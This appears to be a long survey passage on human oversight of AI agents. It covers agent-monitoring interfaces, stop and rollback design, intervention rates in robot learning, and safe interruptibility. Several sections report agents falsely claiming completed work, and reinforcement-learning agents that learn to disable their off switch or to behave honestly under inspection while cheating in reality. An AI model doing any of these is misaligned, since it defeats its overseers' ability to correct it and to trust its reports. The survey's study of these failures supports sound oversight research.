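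The study used recordings, which nobody can take over, so we can't know from it whether people would have taken control of a live agent in time. Based on the study, Tang and colleagues recommend putting the agent's reasons on the page, next to the element it is about to click, and showing which sections it has read and which options it considered. Some products instead require the user to watch whenever the agent is on a banking or email site. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that this requirement doesn't guarantee attention.

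### Finding out what happened

A user who has been away for an hour needs a history of what the agent did. AgentGUI, a program for following several agents at once, separates each agent's reasoning from its actions and their results, and draws a timeline of how long each part took. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for the other. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, though part of that difference comes from one person's score of 50 per cent with the dashboard.

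This test asked participants to look things up. They knew what they were looking for, and the researchers had told them where to find it. Spotting a problem that nobody has asked about is a different task, and so is stopping a running agent. An agent that acts every four seconds takes another 22 actions during those 90 seconds.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft. In the second, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether the agent's finished answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers in 39 per cent of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries,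 so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

The researchers then built the checklist into the full history and compared this with the original display. People who caught an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, and overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent. But when people missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In a safeguard, the gains do not make up for this, because a confident user has less reason to look again.

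### Getting the user's attention

A user who is busy elsewhere needs a signal that takes almost no reading, rather than more messages from the agent. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 newcomers use two commercial agents and found that an overwhelming amount of communication was one of the five main barriers.

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, tested a display for users of a software agent. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to make two random errors in each column. Sidekick keeps a small window in view with a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail and a colour. A separate program compares screenshots from before and after each action. The window turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six, and red after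 more than eight, at which point the agent pauses. When the user comes back, Sidekick replays the completed steps with a spoken summary.

| Display | Average spreadsheet errors | Total score on both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2.51 | 148 |
| Chat and a small text window | 2.32 | 139 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 163 |

People using Sidekick had about half as many errors in the spreadsheet, and they did not check on the agent significantly more often or for longer. They scored higher overall than people using ordinary chat, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The text window did no better than chat. Its colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine".

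Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick's features together, so we can't tell which ones helped. Many participants credited the colours, but a couple of wrong scores typed into the right cells might not have caused enough consecutive failures to turn the window yellow, so the replay may have mattered more. A colour of this kind mainly signals that an agent is stuck, and could stay green if the agent emails the wrong customers without difficulty.

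*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the longer periods when the user has no reason to look. It argues that a background task should keep its goal, limits, current state, available controls and history in one place, so that a returning user doesn't have to piece them together from a conversation. The user can then restate the goal, adjust a control or just check the state. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task shrinks to a small label at the edge of the screen and fades after three idle seconds. Controls keep their place and meaning when the task changes, which helps when someone needs a stop button in a hurry.

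The paper argues a position without reporting a user study, and its examples are harmless: background music, clocks and share prices. A faded label would be unsuitable for a question about deleting customer records. Jin and colleagues accept that urgent requests need stronger signals and that several agents may ask at the same time. A display could rank requests by what happens if nobody answers. A question can stay at the edge of the screen if the agent waits for the reply and the delay does little harm. A request should interrupt the user if a payment deadline is approaching.

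### After the user presses stop

Suppose the shop owner sees that the agent has merged two different customers and presses stop, but the agent has already begun to send the emails. The program has to decide whether to abort at once or finish the current step, a choice that Feng and colleagues list among the open problems of such controls. The choice matters less when the steps are small. If the agent is in the middle of changing the database, an immediate abort could leave some records half converted. Many databases avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all, so the program can cancel the whole group. The program can't cancel an email halfway, so it should finish sending the current one and start no others.

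Next, the owner needs a list of what the agent has and has not done: 73 records deleted, 400 emails sent, 731 emails not sent. A message that reads only "Stopped" leaves the owner to find this out.

Third, an undo feature may not reverse everything the agent has done. Claude Code backs up files before it changes them with its own editing tools, and the user can return to an earlier point. But Anthropic states in its documentation that this does not reverse changes made by shell commands. A user who rewinds might therefore recover the edited files but not those a command deleted. Before the user confirms a rewind, the display should list the changes it will not reverse.

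Effects outside the computer need a further action to compensate for them, such as a refund or a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking these compensating actions. Compensating actions can't fully undo some effects, such as a sent email.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm. If that state predates a payment, the agent may have no record of the payment and make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews work in which researchers demonstrated double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding after a restore. The remedy is to keep a record of the agent's outside effects and leave it unchanged during a restore. In the shop, the list of the 400 customers already emailed must be kept so that the agent emails only the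 other 731 on its next run.

The owner's correction also has to survive the rollback, or the agent may merge the same two customers again. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents keeps the correction by restoring the files and leaving the conversation unchanged. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but adds a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, but there the agent requests the rollback and gives the reason. After a human intervention, it is safer to carry over the user's own words, because the agent's summary may miss what the user meant.

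Even an agent that still has the correction may not apply it well. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that received a new instruction partway through a web task, after their clicks had already changed things, and found that even powerful models struggled to adapt. So the display should show the correction ("keep records with different phone numbers") next to the revised plan, and the agent should wait for the user to approve both before it resumes.

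### Evidence from outside the agent

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The log entry was already clear, so a clearer one would not have helped.

The agent's account of its work comes from the same process as its mistakes, so if it misreads a page, it will probably report success. This may partly explain the false confidence in the third study, where the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own history. A requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Such errors are common enough to plan for. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and only 20 per cent logged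 or audited their agents' actions.

Wherever an action matters, then, the display should put the agent's account next to a record from the system in which the effect occurred. For the shop it might look like this:

| The agent's account | Record from the system concerned |
|---|---|
| "Removed 73 duplicates" | Database: 1,204 records before, 1,131 after. Nine deleted records had a different phone number from the one kept. |
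| "Emailed all customers" | Mail server: 1,131 messages accepted, 46 returned. |
| "The old database is no longer in use" | Old database: last order written two minutes ago. |

Automatic tests are limited as evidence of this kind because they cover only what somebody thought of checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 changes to programs, each of which contradicted the written specification but passed every existing test. Tests are also hardly independent of an agent that can edit them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some nevertheless treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

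There are far too many outside records for the user to read. Sun and colleagues therefore use a program with fixed rules to collect evidence from code and tool results, with each item linked to its source. A language model then picks out the decisions that the user should check. They tested this on real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something, and showed the model only what came before the objection. Organising the evidence helped seven of eight models identify these decisions better. The best score was still only 0.518 out of 1, so an empty list of warnings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

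Keeping the records also costs money. Snapshots take up storage, and each mail service, bank or database needs its own connection, with permissions that the agent can't change. On some websites, the page itself is the only thing to check. A second model that compares screenshots takes computing time and makes its own mistakes. The logs may contain customers' addresses or passwords, which makes them a target for theft.

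This extra work is hard to justify for every file an agent opens, but it is reasonable for deletions, payments, messages and anything the agent publishes. In Anthropic's usage study, about eight in 1,000 actions were irreversible. At that rate, the owner could check all the irreversible actions among 1,000 in four minutes, at half a minute each. The record has to appear before each of these actions, while the owner can still prevent it. For a purchase, the display would show the contents of the basket, read from the shop's page, beside the button that pays for it.

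## Whether training on corrections makes interventions rarer

The shop owner who checks eight of a software agent's irreversible actions today should have less work over time if each correction improves the agent, but will have to check just as carefully next year if the agent learns nothing. Researchers usually track this change with the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person is in control. Almost all of the measurements come from robots and simulated cars, where a person takes over with a joystick or a 3D mouse.

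The intervention rate falls in most of these experiments. But it would also fall if operators stopped noticing mistakes, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the agent is making fewer of them.

### Copying the operator

Suppose the warehouse robot heads for the edge of the dock and the operator steers it away for two seconds. At ten steps a second, the computer can record 20 states and the operator's steering in each. It can also record what the robot would have done instead and when the operator stepped in. Training methods differ mainly in which of these records they use.

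The simplest method trains an agent to copy what people do. If it learns only from recorded demonstrations, it sees a good driver in good positions, and a mistake can take it somewhere the recordings don't cover. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 37 steps off course. If it could recover immediately, the average would be one.

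In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, an expert labels the states the agent reaches with the action it should take. The program adds these labels to the training data and regularly retrains the policy, so the agent learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even an expert's labels may be imperfect, because people act partly on their memory of what just happened and may choose differently in the same state.

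Labelling is also awkward while a car is moving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that an expert who isn't fully in control gives worse labels, because the car seems to respond late, and that this can make training less safe. In their version, the expert can take full control at any time, and the policy learns from what the expert does while in control. HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and plain copying in simulated and real driving, although the real task was only driving along a straight road.

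HG-DAgger does not train on the robot's own actions, good or bad. If the operator makes a clumsy correction, the robot learns to copy it.

### Learning from the decision to step in

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which Li, Peng and Zhou introduced in 2022, also uses the fact that the operator rejected the agent's action. It teaches the agent to value the operator's actions above the ones they replaced, and penalizes the agent when the operator has to take over. It needs no reward for the task itself.

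Proxy value propagation simplifies this idea. For every step under human control, the program minimises

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

Here Q is the estimated value of an action in state s, a_h is the operator's action and a_n is the agent's proposed action. The program pushes the value of the operator's action towards 1 and that of the rejected action towards −1, as in the real-vehicle experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues. To value the steps that nobody corrected, it pulls each action's value towards γ times the best value in the next state. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) combined this method with copying the operator's actions in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, each within 15 minutes.

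However, spreading values this way can credit the wrong step. Suppose the robot drives towards the edge and the operator takes over to save it. The robot's last step before the takeover leads to a state where the best action, the operator's, is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, that step receives a value of 0.9, even though it helped make the takeover necessary.

*RLIF* (2023) treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. If the penalty is −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an action five steps earlier gets a value of about −0.59, so the robot learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a takeover. The correction itself need not be good, since even a nervous driver who grabs the wheel and swerves badly has shown that the car was going the wrong way.

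RLIF depends on when people step in, and their timing is less precise than it assumes. In the *Q-OIL* study, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times, because people were reacting to a longer period without progress. A penalty centred on the last action may therefore fall mostly on a harmless one. When four people later trained simulated robots on two tasks, RLIF did not learn either task in the available steps, while HG-DAgger did moderately well. Four people is a small sample, but many earlier comparisons replaced people with a program that stepped in as soon as an action looked bad.

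### HIL-SERL and its near-perfect robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that combines corrections with an ordinary task reward. A person first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. A classifier learns to recognise success from camera images, and the robot gets a reward only when it completes the task. The operator takes over when the robot is stuck or about to enter a state it can't leave.

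The program keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for experience from training. It puts the operator's corrections in both stores and the robot's own steps only in the second. Each store supplies half of every training batch, so corrections make up a much larger share of the batches than of the data collected during training. But the robot can still depart from the operator's method if another one earns the reward sooner.

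The robots succeeded in all 100 attempts on each of 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory module and assembling a car dashboard. Training took between one and 2.5 hours per task, except for a timing belt task that took six. Policies trained to imitate people had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. For ten of the tasks, these were HG-DAgger policies, trained with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. For the other two, where live corrections were impractical, the policies were trained only to imitate demonstrations. HG-DAgger averaged 54.2 per cent on its ten tasks.

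Corrections made a large difference on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory module in 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled the dashboard.

HIL-SERL's intervention rate fell to zero over training, while HG-DAgger's did not fall consistently. However, HIL-SERL's operators follow instructions to intervene often at first and gradually less as the robot improves, so the decline partly reflects those instructions. The separate tests are better evidence that the robots had learned, although 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

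### Extending one correction into the future

An operator who corrects a car at one moment often has to make the same correction again a few steps later. Cai and colleagues tried to avoid this with Predictive Preference Learning, which trains the policy on the same forecast that the driver sees on the screen. When the driver takes over, the program assumes that the driver would also prefer their action to the car's in each of the next L predicted states. It then minimises

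−E[log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s))] − E[log π(a_h|s)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, a⁺ is the driver's action and a⁻ is the car's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the preference counts. The part with σ gets smaller as the policy shifts from the car's action to the driver's. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, that part is about 0.75, and if the probabilities are the other way round, it is about 0.64. The rest of the formula rewards ordinary copying of the driver's actions, a_h, in the states where the driver really was in control.

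With a trained program in the driver's place, the method succeeded in 81 per cent of test drives when it used both copying and preferences, compared with 42 per cent for copying alone and 4 per cent for preferences alone.

The choice of L, the preference horizon, is a compromise. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the driver's performance and the car's grows no faster than

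√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

δ_dist measures how much the states in the training pairs differ from those the car actually reaches. It shrinks as L grows, because the pairs then cover more of the road ahead. δ_pref measures how far the assumed corrections are from what the driver would really do in those states, and it grows with L. ε is the error left after training. If the driver swerves left around a parked car, swerving left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later, but after a full second it may take the car into oncoming traffic. In the driving task, four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

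With real people and 10,000 training steps for each method, the results were:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success in tests without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% |

The new method used about two fifths fewer human steps than proxy value propagation and produced a much better driver. The car still failed in about a quarter of its test drives, compared with 5 per cent for the human expert. These results come from a simulator, and the method assumes that the human always knows the best correction.

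### Robots trained in 2026

Several 2026 methods are designed to identify which of the robot's steps made a takeover necessary. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that copies 20 demonstrations, leaves it unchanged and trains a second policy to adjust its actions. In each training episode, the first two takeovers each lower the reward of the three preceding steps, by 0.05 for the step closest to the takeover, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the earliest. Later takeovers carry no penalty. These penalties are tiny compared with the reward of 10 for completing the task.

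The penalties still had a clear effect on a simple peg-in-hole task. With them, the robot reached 100 per cent success after 8 minutes and the human share of control approached zero. Without them, it was at 92 per cent after 30 minutes and had needed help throughout. On a harder version of the task, people had to help for longer. The robot takes seven steps a second, so the penalties cover less than half a second, which may be too short for tasks in which people let the robot stall for longer before stepping in.

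Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to locate the mistake that led to a takeover. A program learns from demonstrations to estimate how complete a task is, from 0 to 1. If this estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, the program marks the stretch that follows as the likely mistake. It then lowers the values of the actions in that stretch if the robot's current value estimates rank its own action above the operator's. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 for HIL-SERL, and the human share of control was 32.3 per cent, compared with 47.1. On the hardest task, success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent, but a person still controlled 47.2 per cent of the steps.

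Copying people helps a robot early in training but can hold it back later. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot close to the kinds of action that people have taken, but doesn't penalise it for acting differently within that range. After about 70 minutes of training on routing a two-branched cable, the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes without help, and the intervention rate was zero. A variant that also penalised every departure from a human-like action reached only 45 per cent, with people in control for 11.3 per cent of the steps. In final tests without a person, the full method succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of attempts on five tasks. However, the robot did slightly better at assembling gears without the limit on its actions.

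All three studies used HIL-SERL for comparison, and it did far worse than in 2024. A simulated experiment in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason.

| Who tested HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 real tasks | 100% on each |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 5 real tasks | 10 to 85% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 5 real tasks | 0 to 100% |
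| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 real tasks | 0 to 16.7% |
| Ankile and colleagues | Simulated nut and peg, narrow range of starting positions | 94% |
| Ankile and colleagues | The same task, broad range | 2% |

A robot can evidently learn to work almost independently in a small range of situations and remain helpless outside it. Training time may explain some of the other differences. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed at most 45 minutes of training per task, while training on most of the original tasks took longer. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

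Intervention rates from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, as the two towel-folding figures for HIL-SERL also showed.

### What else can lower the rate

The intervention rate depends on the operator and the tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose that over N steps the agent gets into d dangerous situations. The operator notices a share c of them, also steps in f times when there was no danger, and keeps control for ℓ steps each time. Then

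intervention rate = (d × c + f) × ℓ / N

Training should reduce d. But the rate also falls if a tired operator notices less (smaller c), an operator becomes more tolerant of odd behaviour (smaller f, and perhaps smaller c), or each takeover gets shorter (smaller ℓ).

Easier tasks reduce d even if the robot learns nothing. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed in about 53 per cent of attempts from that quarter and in fewer than 1 per cent from the rest. If an operator gradually stopped placing objects in those positions, the robot's failures would almost disappear.

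Harder tasks can hide an improvement in the same way. Ankile and colleagues started many training episodes where the robot had just failed, so that the operator would spend time on the cases it couldn't yet handle. In tests from new positions, the resulting policies succeeded more often than those trained from evenly spread positions, even though people had controlled about the same share of steps during training with both methods.

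Even on a single task, a lower intervention rate doesn't always mean a better robot. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured the results after 30 minutes of block insertion. One reduced version succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, and people controlled 45.0 per cent of the steps. With the other, people controlled fewer steps, 41.3 per cent, but the robot succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts.

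The size of a drop can also mislead, because a system that starts with a higher intervention rate has more room to reduce it. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system called Sirius. But ARMADA needed more human help in the first round because of the way it rewinds the robot.

### A halved rate with more missed dangers

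In its first week, the warehouse robot takes 100,000 steps and gets into 200 dangerous situations. By week eight it has improved and gets into 150. The operator has become used to a robot that mostly operates safely, and now notices 70 per cent of the dangers instead of 90. Each takeover lasts 40 steps.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 8 if the operator had stayed alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 200 | 150 | 150 |
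| Dangers the operator stops | 180 | 105 | 135 |
| Dangers the operator misses | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Needless takeovers | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Steps under human control | 10,000 | 5,000 | 8,200 |
| Intervention rate | 10% | 5% | 8.2% |

The intervention rate has halved, but missed dangers have more than doubled. If the operator had stayed equally alert, the robot's improvement would have lowered the rate only to 8.2 per cent. The rest of the drop occurred because the operator became less alert. A manager who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the operator could now watch a second robot.

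The decline in this example is invented, but it is smaller than the one among the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

### Which studies can tell the causes apart

Testing the robot without a person is the most useful check, because a tired operator can't improve the result. ReF-HIL and Predictive Preference Learning both run their final tests this way. Res-HIL also used the same 50 starting positions for every method and every test, so easier tasks can't explain higher success.

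These tests show that the robot improved, but not how much of the fall in interventions is due to that improvement, because the operator's standards may also have changed. Iavorskaia and colleagues gave their operators a written rule to take over when the current motion would probably cause failure, damage or a departure the robot couldn't recover from, and to let go once it could recover. The rule limits how far an operator's standards can drift, but judgments of what will "probably" cause damage can still shift somewhat.

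Ankile and colleagues ran the methods in random order and hid from the operator which one was running, both in training and in 2,550 test episodes. An operator who hoped the new method would win therefore could not favour it by intervening less often. Operators could still tire, but this design should spread the effects of fatigue evenly across the methods.

Some researchers replace the human operator with a program that applies a fixed rule. Cai and colleagues did this in several comparisons, and their method still needed less help than the methods they compared it with. But such a program may not behave like a person. *Q-OIL* compared how six training methods ranked with real people and with different simulated operators. A simulated operator that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the people did, while one that reacted to single bad actions matched the people's ranking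 less well.

None of these studies measured whether operators became slower or more tolerant during training. Researchers could test this with a design from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Every participant watched the same recorded run of a simulated tracked robot up to the point where they stepped in, so any difference in timing came from the person. If operators watched twenty 15-second clips of this kind, five minutes in total, before and after weeks of training a robot, researchers could measure the change in c directly.

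### Success and harm

A robot can also complete its task in a harmful way. One Res-HIL task was to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL's success rate was 84 per cent by this standard, but 100 per cent if pushing the lid through counted as success. An operator who cared only about the finished result would have had no reason to intervene.

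Both Luo, Xu and colleagues and Liu, Liu and colleagues report success, speed or training time, and human control, but neither group reports damage or dangerous contact separately. Luo, Wang and colleagues had operators mark states from which the robot could not recover and used these marks in training, but they don't give the number of marked states in their main results.

Other studies come closer to measuring safety. Peng and colleagues tracked crashes in simulation, and Cai and colleagues tracked both a safety cost during training and the share of human control. *GAINS* (2026) has the robot choose actions by how badly they might turn out rather than their average result, and reports less unsafe exploration in simulation and on two real robots. Like the cost limits in constrained learning, these measures cover only the harms someone has defined.

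In the training episodes of Ankile and colleagues, the robot and its operator together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts. The other 20 or so failed even though a person was watching, some because of a mistake that nobody could undo, such as knocking an object off the table. For judging a safeguard, the number of failures is more informative than the intervention rate, but it leaves out near misses. To find the 45 missed dangers in the warehouse, someone would have to review recordings of periods when nobody stepped in, because the intervention log does not include them.

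## What an agent learns from being overridden

An agent learns from an operator's interventions, but not always what the operator intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is what its designers want. But it rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going outside is now worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

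If the operator had stopped the robot because of a dangerous drop outside, staying indoors would have been the right lesson. An algorithm that learns only from rewards can't tell these two cases apart.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the robot picks action a with probability

θI(s) × π_int(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

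Here π is the robot's own policy and π_int is the one the operator imposes, such as "stop moving". I(s) is 1 if state s contains a stop signal and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the signal takes effect. A learning agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions were, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Two standard algorithms differ on this. Both keep an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action and move it towards a target after each step:

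Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

If the operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa treats the stop as the robot's next action when it updates its value estimates, which lowers the estimated value of the action that led to the stop. Q-learning instead updates using the action it estimates to be best, even though the operator prevented the robot from taking it.

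Suppose the warehouse robot is at a junction. The short route runs along the edge of the dock and takes two steps, while the long route takes four. Delivering the parcel earns 10 points on the last step, and γ is 0.9. On the short route, the operator stops the robot nine times in ten, and the trip ends with no points. The robot can also spend one step disabling its stop button before taking the short route. Once learning has settled, the short route is worth

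Q-learning: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Sarsa: 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.9

| Choice at the junction | Value under Q-learning | Value under Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9 | 0.9 |
| Long route | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Disable the button, then take the short route | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The Q-learning robot doesn't disable the button, because that would waste a step, but the Sarsa robot does. If the designers put the button out of reach, the Sarsa robot takes the long route, which is probably what the operator wanted.

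Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing only its target, which now uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. This restores the short route's value to 9.

The Q-learning robot will keep choosing the edge for as long as it runs, so the operator will have to keep stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the robot a correct reward, which would itself discourage the dangerous route. Often, though, the operator is there because the reward leaves out some dangers. In that case, safe interruptibility prevents the robot from learning to tamper with the button, but it also prevents the robot from learning to avoid the edge.

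The proof for these algorithms also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the robot can get from any state to any other. A robot destroyed by a fall cannot return to its earlier states, so the proof does not cover some of the catastrophes that matter most.

The robot must also keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always stopped it at the edge would prevent this, so the stop signal has to fail occasionally. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, θ, the probability that the signal works, is 1 − 1/log t after t steps. The signal would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, and 3.6 per cent after a trillion. Those rates may be acceptable when the operator is keeping a robot out of the rain, but they are too high when a failure could let it go over a drop.

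Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for later work. If an operator switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should not resist, but it should first put down any box it is carrying. A robot that doesn't take interruptions into account when it plans has no reason to put the box down.

### Which algorithms adapt to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to every case in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose, whether an operator, a shield or a damaged motor caused the difference. It distinguishes two ways an agent can adapt. The agent can steer towards states with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by appearing harmless during an inspection.

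They tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, an operator may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Overrides it allows for | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | None | No | Yes |
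| Sarsa with the executed next action | Those at later steps | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | All | Yes | No |

An evolution strategy tries many policies and favours those that earn the most reward, so it adapts to anything that affects total reward. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore random moves for the same reason they ignore an operator's interventions.

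Whether an algorithm adapts to being overridden depends on which next action it uses in its target. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm was on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. But both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, and only one adapts.

In a third test, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in each. If the agent chose reality, the operator first checked how its policy behaved in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the operator aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

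Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that ignores overrides chose reality, tried to cheat and were caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and cheated. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the full 3 points. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable, even though they received the least reward, because their behavior reveals the flaw in the reward. Their argument is persuasive as long as someone looks at why the operator keeps stepping in. The evolution strategy would have produced a falling intervention rate and a perfect record in the simulator.

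### Recording and penalising a blocked action

When a shield replaces an action, the step has two actions, the one the robot proposed and the one it carried out. The designers have to decide which one the robot learns from. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. If the robot proposes "left" near the edge and the shield makes it brake, they are:

| What the computer stores | What the robot can learn |
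|---|---|
| "Left", with the reward for braking | Proposing "left" is as good as braking |
| "Left", with the reward for braking minus a penalty | Proposing "left" is worse than braking |
| "Brake", with its reward | What braking is worth, but nothing about "left" |
| Two entries, "left" with a penalty and "brake" without | What braking is worth, and that "left" is worse |

In the drone simulation, storing the agent's proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action, alone or as a second entry, helped only when the shield substituted the closest safe action, and made performance worse when the shield substituted a random safe action.

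The choice of which action to store can also undo safe interruptibility. At the junction, the operator's interventions did not affect what Q-learning learned because the computer stored "stop" as the robot's action. If the computer instead stores "drive on" with the result of stopping, driving on is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 point and the value of the short route falls to 0.9. Disabling the button is worth 8.1, so it becomes the best choice for Q-learning too. Langlois and Everitt point out that the same change would teach a Q-learning agent to avoid the whisky.

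Designers should therefore store the proposed action when they want the robot to adapt to something, such as damage to its motors or a shield it can't tamper with. Storing the executed action is safer when the robot can reach its stop button.

The size of the penalty also matters. If a projecting shield cuts every steering angle above 5 degrees to 5, a robot that proposes 6 degrees and one that proposes 40 do the same thing and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A robot that proposes 40 degrees gets no sign that 39 would be an improvement. A fixed penalty doesn't help much, because it is the same at both angles. A penalty of 0.1 per degree of correction subtracts 3.5 points from the reward at 40 degrees and 0.1 at 6, so each reduction toward 5 degrees raises the reward. The paper cites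 earlier experiments, some with a real drone, in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends penalising an agent for corrections instead of actual violations, because a correction comes before any harm. It argues that an agent trained this way behind a shield should end up proposing only safe actions. This reasoning holds for a robot that learns perfectly. If the shield reduces a proposed 40 degrees to 5, proposing 5 produces the same movement without the penalty. In practice, the penalty can also deter a robot from pursuing its task, as it did in Thumm and colleagues' navigation experiment.

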